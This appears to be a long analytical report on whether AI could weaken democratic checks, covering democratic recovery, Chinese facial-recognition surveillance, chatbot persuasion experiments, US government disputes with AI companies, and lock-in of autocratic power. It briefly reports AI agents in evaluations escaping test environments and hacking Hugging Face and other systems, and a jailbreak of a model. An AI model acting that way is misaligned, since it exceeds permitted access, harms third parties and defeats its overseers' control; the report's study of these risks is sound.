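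Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) acknowledges that the government had a mandate to repair the damage, but criticises its methods. The constitution already provided a way to impeach a president through the Constitutional Court, but the government chose not to use it. The government gave the public five days to comment on the amendment, which also introduced a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges that would remove the court's president. Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges in 2011 to force out senior ones, and the EU's highest court ruled that unlawful.

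Magyar faced the same choice as Tusk, but he had enough seats to act quickly and did so. If he had waited for Orbán's appointees to leave, they could have blocked his programme for years, as Duda and the Tribunal did in Poland. But he has also shown the next party with 54 per cent of the vote how easily it can remove a president and part of a court. Hungarians can clearly dismiss their government again, but whether they have regained strong checks on it will depend partly on the new constitution Magyar has promised.

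### Is ten years too late?

A V-Dem policy brief published before the Hungarian election found that no democracy that broke down had regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. It called reversal after that point "close to impossible". Hungary's decline lasted about sixteen years, so if its scores return to their old level, it will be a prominent exception. The government's election defeat is only the first step toward recovery, and V-Dem has not yet published scores for 2026.

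Even if the rule had no exceptions, it wouldn't prove that autocracies become harder to reverse as they age. Suppose 100 democracies break down. In 50 of them, a strong opposition has a 30 per cent chance of restoring democracy each year, and in the other 50 a weak one has a 2 per cent chance. In the first year, 16 of the 100 recover. After ten years, only one or two of the countries with strong oppositions are still autocracies, along with about 41 of the others, and the recovery rate for those left has fallen to about 3 per cent a year. The rate falls because nearly all the countries with strong oppositions have recovered, even though no country's own chances have changed.

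Autocrats probably do gain strength over time, because they can replace more judges and buy more newspapers. But the ten-year pattern can't show how much of the effect is due to this and how much is due to some countries having been difficult cases from the start. The difference matters a great deal to someone advising an opposition, because the first explanation means that delay is dangerous.

Longer histories don't settle whether there is a threshold either. In Songhori's AI-generated scores for twelve countries, the largest change in each was a rupture that strengthened the state, such as the Chilean coup of 1973, the Communist victory in China in 1949 or the American Civil War. This is weak evidence that politics moves in jumps, because the scores are mostly ten years apart, which makes Hitler's 52 days look the same as Erdoğan's decade. Changes in the state power scores also barely tracked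 changes in V-Dem's. And wars and coups are large shocks that would move a country a long way whether or not it had crossed a threshold.

In the dated cases, democracies broke down over periods ranging from weeks to more than a decade, and neither fast nor slow breakdowns were reliably permanent. Repairing a democracy is slower and less complete than removing its leader, as in Poland, so some hysteresis (damage that persists after its cause is gone) is likely. The cases don't establish a level of damage from which no democracy has recovered.

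That conclusion comes from cases where rulers depended on people, and several democracies recovered because someone did not cooperate. Brazilian commanders refused to join a coup. Someone in Peru leaked a tape. Hungarian officials counted the votes and handed over the ministries, and Orbán either had no force willing and able to stop them or chose not to use one. If AI systems loyal to the ruler replaced these people, the historical recovery rate would no longer be a good guide. Wealth might also protect democracies less, if rich ones have survived because their governments needed educated, well-paid workers.

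Losing the ability to recover from democratic breakdowns would matter even if AI made them no more common. In recent years, about 1.5 per cent of democracies have broken down each year, but others have recovered or emerged to replace them. If breakdowns continued at that rate and no democracies recovered or emerged, half of today's democracies would be gone in about 46 years.

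## What AI has measurably done to surveillance and persuasion

The historical record of recovery would also be a poorer guide if AI helped rulers prevent protest or steer opinion. Researchers have measured some of both effects. The best evidence on protest comes from Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition, and the best on opinion from experiments in which people discussed politics with a chatbot.

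### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI strengthens an autocracy and whether the autocracy strengthens its AI industry in return. The four economists gathered 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

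Police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much figures vary, police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. This means about 18 more incidents were followed by about 0.7 of an extra contract, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. A booming city might have more protests and more police technology without one causing the other, so the economists also used the weather. On days when people elsewhere in China are protesting, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest happens, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. Unrest that depended on the weather in this way raised purchases by more, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

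Measuring whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy most where unrest is common, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from the police systems rather than from some general advantage of well-run cities.

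This is the clearest measured case of a ruler gaining power over society, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's standard errors are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The police also chose how much AI to buy, so other differences between cities could explain part of the result. The analysis fits a straight line, so it couldn't reveal a threshold if one existed.

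Police forces that bought facial recognition were hiring fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The drop in hiring is an early, small-scale example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, a state that needs fewer people to keep order. The shift to desk work also fits Gunitsky and Schneier's reply, because the state came to rely more on skilled staff who handle its information.

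The companies benefited too. Two years after its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products, or 48.6 per cent more, than it otherwise would have. Many of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firm's chance of starting to export also tripled, but from a low base. The 7,837 firms in the study had only 176 export deals between them.

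Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve AI. But if police buy facial recognition because of unrest, and it reduces unrest, they have less reason to buy more. The cycle keeps strengthening the regime only if each improvement in the software makes police control more effective, and Beraja and colleagues do not measure whether it does. They also do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data end in 2020, before language models could read messages and reports in bulk, so newer systems may have a larger effect.

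### How little AI a crackdown needs

More recent work suggests that some of China's surveillance is less sophisticated than it looks. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses public documents and investigative reports to compare AI systems from six countries. China's system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, gathers biometric, medical, location and phone data on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but it reportedly selects people for detention using simple fixed rules rather than predictions learned from data. Officials can record, for example, that someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission.

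These crude rules fit Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument that a state scanning its whole population will mostly get false alarms. But a government willing to detain large numbers of innocent people needs only a list and enough police and guards to act on it. China had both in Xinjiang, so the AI's weakness did little to protect anyone there.

Russia's example is smaller and more selective. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system for the metro, as an easier way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to reports that Sania and colleagues cite. They also arrested some past protesters shortly before public holidays, when no new protest had begun. The 141 detentions are a tiny number for a city of Moscow's size, but the figure excludes people who stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them, and nobody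 has measured how many did.

### The same tools in democracies

The other four systems are in countries that V-Dem classed as democracies. In the United States, Flock Safety has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations, which own the data their cameras collect. Informal sharing between these owners and the police can give federal agencies information that state law would otherwise keep from them. Officers have to record a reason for each search, but many give reasons so vague that an auditor learns nothing from them.

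In Britain, police use facial-recognition vans without a specific law on the technology, so the officers operating them have wide discretion. Israel's armed forces used a system called Lavender to recommend people in Gaza as military targets. Investigative reports put its error rate at 10 per cent and said analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was male. The army said analysts checked targets against international law. If the reports are right, a human formally approved each decision but did little to restrain the system.

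Amsterdam tested a system called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. Developers found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens. The city shut it down after a series of bias audits.

Sania and colleagues conclude that a country's type of government does not determine whether its AI systems enable authoritarian practices. Their method makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because they looked for features that help repression and left features that restrain it for later work. Their cases suggest that the type of government does matter. The two systems with substantial public information about their testing were British and Dutch, and only the Dutch city that ran one of them formally dismantled its system. Six cases, chosen partly because documents were available, also can't show how common such abuses are.

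The study shows that a would-be autocrat elected in a rich democracy might not have to build a surveillance state from nothing, because the cameras and linked databases would already be there. The leader would only need to change who could search them and why. That would speed up democratic backsliding, but the study doesn't show that backsliding would become irreversible.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

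*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults and had them discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

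Conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, for example from 40 to about 49. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had initially disagreed. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were more persuasive than models told to use stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, so these results give little support to fears that chatbots will persuade people by exploiting each person's psychology.

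Models were less accurate when they used this approach. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, 29.7 per cent of claims were inaccurate, against 16 per cent on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to come from making so many claims, and a model that made only true claims might persuade just as well if it could find enough of them.

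*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccurate claims, whether they came from the AI or a human.

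AI's effects on opinion fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the change remained after a month. Five to ten months after the later experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Opinion mostly drifts back when the persuasion stops, so a ruler who relied on chatbots would have to keep using them.

### From opinions to petitions

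Checks on power depend on what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

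The models and instructions that changed opinions most were different from those that got the most signatures. Giving people information was the most effective way to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to act. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

This result may favour society more than rulers. A protest movement often has many sympathisers who never turn up, and an AI that could bring out even a few of them would help it organise. But a ruling party could use the same method to get its own supporters to vote or attend rallies. Signing a petition in Britain is also easy and safe, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot could persuade someone to join a protest where the police have facial recognition.

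### When nobody pays people to talk politics

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

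Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one question as a hypothetical referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. Hidden persuasion shifted it by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

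The chatbot rarely had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. This rarity only partly explains the weak result. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. If small nudges built up until people suddenly changed sides, the more exposed group should have moved further, although even those users averaged fewer than two conversations containing persuasive messages.

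Users of the persuasive chatbot were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but lose more customers, and outsiders could catch it by asking the chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and that a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Their test also depended on users having other chatbots to switch to, and a government that allowed only one would lose much less by annoying them.

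### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, which found that 21 per cent of American adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue for the November 2026 midterm elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September concerned elections or voting. About one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. The survey and usage figures are compatible, since a person may ask one question about a candidate among hundreds on other subjects.

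The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting, and 14 per cent of their answers in October were wrong or outdated (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the website.

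An error rate of 14 per cent is bad for anyone who relies on the answers, because missing a registration deadline can prevent someone from voting. It doesn't mean that 14 per cent of voters were misled, since the nonprofit chose the questions and many real voters would already know the answer or check it elsewhere. Random mistakes also don't favour the government over the opposition. They would weaken a check on power only if they kept one side's voters away more than the other's, and the nonprofit did not test for that. Companies can also correct such errors, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

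None of these experiments measured votes in a real election, where a large experimental effect can shrink to a small one. Suppose one voter in ten has a persuasive conversation with AI a month before the vote, every conversation favours the same candidate and moves the voter's support by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts until election day. If support translated directly into votes, the candidate would gain 0.4 percentage points (0.1 × 10 × 0.4), which could decide a very close race but not most others. These assumptions are generous. In practice, some conversations would favour the other candidate and cancel part of the effect.

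Someone who wins a very close race can still go on to dismantle the courts. A small persuasive effect could therefore tip a country that is already near a balance point, but these experiments don't show that persuasion brings countries to that point.

### Who gains from cheap persuasion

Groups outside government can use persuasive AI too. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small public model write at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. A second model, a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, then picked the most promising reply. With this help, the small model was at least as persuasive as an ordinary 2024 version of GPT-4o. An opposition party, a charity, a fraudster or a foreign intelligence service could do the same with a modest budget. If both sides have access, persuasive AI need not shift the balance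 between them, though judging by Kunievsky's model, it could still change how divided the public is.

A government can gain power over society if it controls what people can hear. It could block rival chatbots, require the approved one to defend its policies, and use police AI to find people who organise against it. Persuasion and surveillance would then reinforce each other, because no rival chatbot would rebut the approved one and the risk of being found would deter anyone still unconvinced from organising. Experiments in open societies can't measure this combination, and the Chinese data on facial recognition cover only surveillance.

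AI companies can gain an advantage even when every campaign has the same model. In their 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If two parties contact voters with the same AI, and it writes excellent arguments for cutting taxes but only cautious summaries of the case for breaking up AI companies, the company has an advantage over both parties on the question of breakups.

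## Who prevails when governments, AI companies and voters collide

An AI company can decide which arguments its models will make and which military jobs they may do. In 2026, a dispute over military uses brought Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, into open conflict with the US government.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for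 lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out.

These restrictions existed only in a contract. Anthropic could neither see what the department asked Claude to do nor switch off a model already in use, so it depended on the department to follow them.

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before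 the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military business.

Several agencies stopped using Claude that day, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. So one company's refusal did little to limit what the department could do, much as Nixon needed only one official willing to fire the prosecutor in 1973. But as in 1973, the public learned from the refusal what the government wanted.

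### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had invoked two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the measures within a month, and the government complied. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had also stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, a senior official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and Lin gave weight to that email. She concluded that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

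The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed and upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found no retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many constraints might shut down mid-operation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, groups that filed briefs for Anthropic included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

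The two courts differed on what makes a supplier risky. Lin thought the statute she was applying was aimed at an adversary who might sabotage a system. The Washington majority, applying a newer law, did not require evidence of hostility. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that this reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but every current AI model is somewhat unpredictable, so the department could probably exclude any developer on similar grounds.

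The best argument on the government's side is that nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can limit an army for good reasons could also do it for bad ones. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's lawyer replied at a hearing in May that a government that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin agreed that the department could choose its own supplier, but she struck down the punishment that went with the choice.

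Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost its defence business, while the department turned to another supplier. The courts prevented Anthropic from also losing the business of every other federal agency and every company that sells to the military. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) predicted in March that the designation would not stick, which has so far proved half right. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

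### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 that day.

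RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, says the order reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. CEPA, a think tank, notes that American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. A company could therefore pass the government's review and still suddenly lose its product.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. The public saw the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that nobody has settled whether a chatbot exports anything when it answers a person abroad. Export-control law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the administrative-law rules that Lin applied to the Pentagon. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional objections, but it complied,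 and Commerce, not a court, ended the shutdown.

Some critics suspected the order was revenge, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* presents it as another move in the administration's feud with Anthropic. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, to hold back a model. That makes a real security worry more likely, though it doesn't rule out a grudge. Because Commerce did not publish its reasons, outsiders could not tell whether it had acted properly.

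Anthropic did not object to government power over AI in general. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. He wanted rules that applied to every company and that companies could read in advance.

### Licensing without a licence

On paper, the administration had rejected mandatory licensing. Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly did not authorise it, and called instead for a voluntary framework under which the government could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies would build a classified test of hacking ability, and developers could ask whether an unreleased model met its threshold.

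OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

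Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent, but people with different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary licensing system in practice. OpenAI did agree to a short delay, and no company has yet shown what happens if it refuses. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic's best models offline. After that, a company would need a lot of confidence to treat the next request as optional.

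Informal requests also help the government avoid the courts. Just Security argued that judges would quickly block a mandatory permit system if Congress had not authorised it. But when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a judge to block. Competitors and the public may also find it hard to sue over a decision they know little about.

A government with this power could make demands unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. He does not claim that this has happened. It would be a mild version of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues, and under an unpublished framework the Democrats might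 never find out.

Even so, the executive cannot control every model this way. Commerce could shut off Fable 5 because people reached it through Anthropic, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones, so the public has a weaker fallback that Washington cannot easily remove.

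### A check on companies, or a freer president?

The June order is good evidence that an AI company cannot yet defy the US government. Anthropic obeyed within hours, although the order cut off its best products worldwide. This should somewhat reduce fear of a coup by a company leader, since nonplus identifies a government that could stop the company as the main obstacle to such a coup.

The same order makes a president more powerful. A company can check the executive by refusing to supply a tool, as Anthropic did in February. If the president can switch off that company's products for reasons nobody else may examine, the next company is less likely to refuse. Some people will welcome the loss of this private check because it had no democratic mandate, but losing it leaves the executive freer unless courts or legislators impose limits instead.

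In 2026 the courts only partly checked the administration. Judge Lin stopped the broadest punishments, but the appeals court let the military one stand. Both cases involved a public dispute, a written decision and a company willing to sue. That summer the administration intervened through a private letter and a request, and both interventions ended quickly. Lin took up to a month to issue her first order, which was fast for a court, but Fable 5 came back after 18 days and GPT-5.6 reached the public after 12. An administration that keeps its interventions that short can often finish before a judge rules.

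Congress did less. The law Lin applied requires the secretary to explain a designation to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters did not describe what milder measures he had considered, but Lin, rather than Congress, treated the omission as significant. Congress's response to the framework by August consisted of bills such as the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and a letter from several senators asking for information.

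There is a serious argument for letting the executive act first. If a jailbreak did expose a powerful hacking tool, waiting a month for a hearing could be disastrous. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the June order was blunt because there was no standard process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies for them. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The executive could still act almost as quickly, but officials would have to justify emergency actions soon afterwards, which nobody made them do in June.

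### Promises at the White House

On 29 September, four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

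A constitution limits the government and usually lets people go to court when the government breaks it. This agreement covers companies' conduct, and because it is a moral commitment, nobody has a right to enforce it. The audits could still give regulators and voters facts to act on if the auditors are independent and publish their findings. But the agreement does nothing about secret letters or unpublished frameworks, and an administration that wants to punish a company for breaking its commitment would still have to use another power.

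### California, Brussels and the ballot box

Other authorities can act against AI companies without giving the president more power. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

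California took four months to sue, and a verdict could take years, so the suit could not have stopped an attack in progress. But the state has to make its accusations in public and prove them, and OpenAI can answer them and appeal. If California wins, other developers will learn more about what the law requires of them than they did from the Commerce letter, which mainly showed them that the government could shut them down.

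The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

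These powers come from a published law, which limits the Commission as well as the companies. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to act on the incidents that prompted its investigation. That would frustrate anyone who wants safer testing, but it would also be an example of a law restraining a regulator.

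Voters won the clearest victory over the industry. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

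These voters had leverage that did not depend on their jobs. AI companies need land, electricity and water, and a town can refuse to provide them even if no employer needs its residents. If enough towns refuse, they could slow the growth of computing power. But a company that loses one vote can look for a site in another town, and a local ballot on water use doesn't let voters influence which models the Pentagon buys or which ones the Commerce Department switches off.

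## Whether concentrated power could be made permanent

In 2026, people who lost disputes over AI could usually appeal, sue again or wait for the next election. Power would be permanent if nobody ever got another chance like that. To make power permanent, AI would have to remove whatever has ended autocrats' rule in the past.

### How autocrats have fallen

Most autocrats who lose power against their will lose it to people they work with. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 in ways their country's rules did not allow, and could establish how 303 of them fell.

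| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders include ministers, close allies and the security forces. The table leaves out natural deaths and constitutional exits, so it omits Stalin, who died of a stroke. It also counts leaders, not regimes. When Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, Soviet citizens gained no new way to restrain their ruler.

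Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of autocrats' exits and popular protest for a larger one. Svolik describes how a leader can start as first among equals, take a little more power each time his allies hesitate to rebel, and end up too strong for them to threaten. It took a foreign invasion to bring down Saddam Hussein and an uprising to bring down Muammar Qaddafi.

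*The rise predicts the fall* finds that leaders who overthrow a whole regime are much less likely to be ousted than those who take power through normal succession, because winning shows rivals how strong and loyal the leader's supporters are. A coup carried out with AI might deter rivals in the same way, and the AI systems might be less likely than human supporters to change sides later.

Svolik's counts give a rough idea of how much loyal machines could help autocrats stay in power. Suppose autocrats last ten years on average before someone removes them, and each kind of removal is a constant, independent risk. Eliminating the danger from insiders would raise the average to about 31 years. Eliminating uprisings and pressure to democratise as well would raise it to about 84. Real risks aren't independent, since generals often act when crowds are already in the streets. But even on these generous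 assumptions, rulers would still face some risk of removal, and most would die before anyone removed them.

A regime can outlive its founder only if successors keep it going. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), called succession the key to totalitarian longevity. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan thinks future leaders who see how people live elsewhere may lose faith in the system, but a state that shields them from the outside world falls dangerously behind its rivals. He therefore most feared technology that solves the succession problem and a world government, which would leave no rivals.

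### Closing the exits one by one

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could remove all these ways for concentrated power to end. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, though it need not be superhuman. They define lock-in as the point when some important feature of the long-term future, uncertain until then, becomes largely settled. They mainly argue that lock-in would be feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would bring it about.

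Curing old age would not be enough to make a dictator's power permanent. Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years, presumably because most would fall in some other way. An AI system that carried on a ruler's aims after death could do more. The pharaoh Akhenaten used his reign to stop the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and the old practices gradually returned after he died. Written orders can't anticipate every case, but an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the ruler could judge new ones roughly as the ruler would have.

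The regime would have to protect that system from damage, a problem engineers have mostly solved. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error at a given point, and the computer uses whatever most copies contain. The chance of a wrong result is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Regular repairs prevent errors from piling up, and keeping copies on different continents protects them from fires and earthquakes. The method works only if the copies fail independently.

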